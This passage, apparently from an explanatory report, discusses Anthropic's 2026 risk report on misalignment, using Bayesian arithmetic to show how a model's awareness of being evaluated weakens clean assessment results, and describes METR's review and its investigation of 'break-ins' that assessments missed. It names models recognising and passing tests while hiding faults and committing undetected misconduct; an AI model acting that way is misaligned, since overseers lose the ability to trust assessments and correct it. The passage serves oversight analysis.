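The conclusion is stronger than any one of the four grounds could support alone, so it depends on the grounds being at least partly independent. Evaluation awareness weakens that assumption. Suppose experience with earlier models suggests a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden fault, and the alignment assessment would catch such a fault 80% of the time. After a clean assessment, the chance falls to (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2%. If the model recognises most tests and the assessment would catch the fault only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 8.2%. The 10% may also be too low if earlier models passed their assessments by recognising the tests.

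The break-ins bear on that 80%. They show that an assessment can miss serious misconduct, which should make a clean result less reassuring, though they are not evidence that Claude has a hidden long-term goal, and Anthropic found no sign of one. The report lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

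METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during that process. A reviewer with this access can judge whether the stated evidence supports the conclusion but can't check the transcripts behind that evidence or find out what the tests missed.

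By contrast, METR had extensive internal data when it questioned Anthropic's judgement about the early-warning threshold for automated research. It also has wide access for its separate investigation of the break-ins. For an initial eight weeks, METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.
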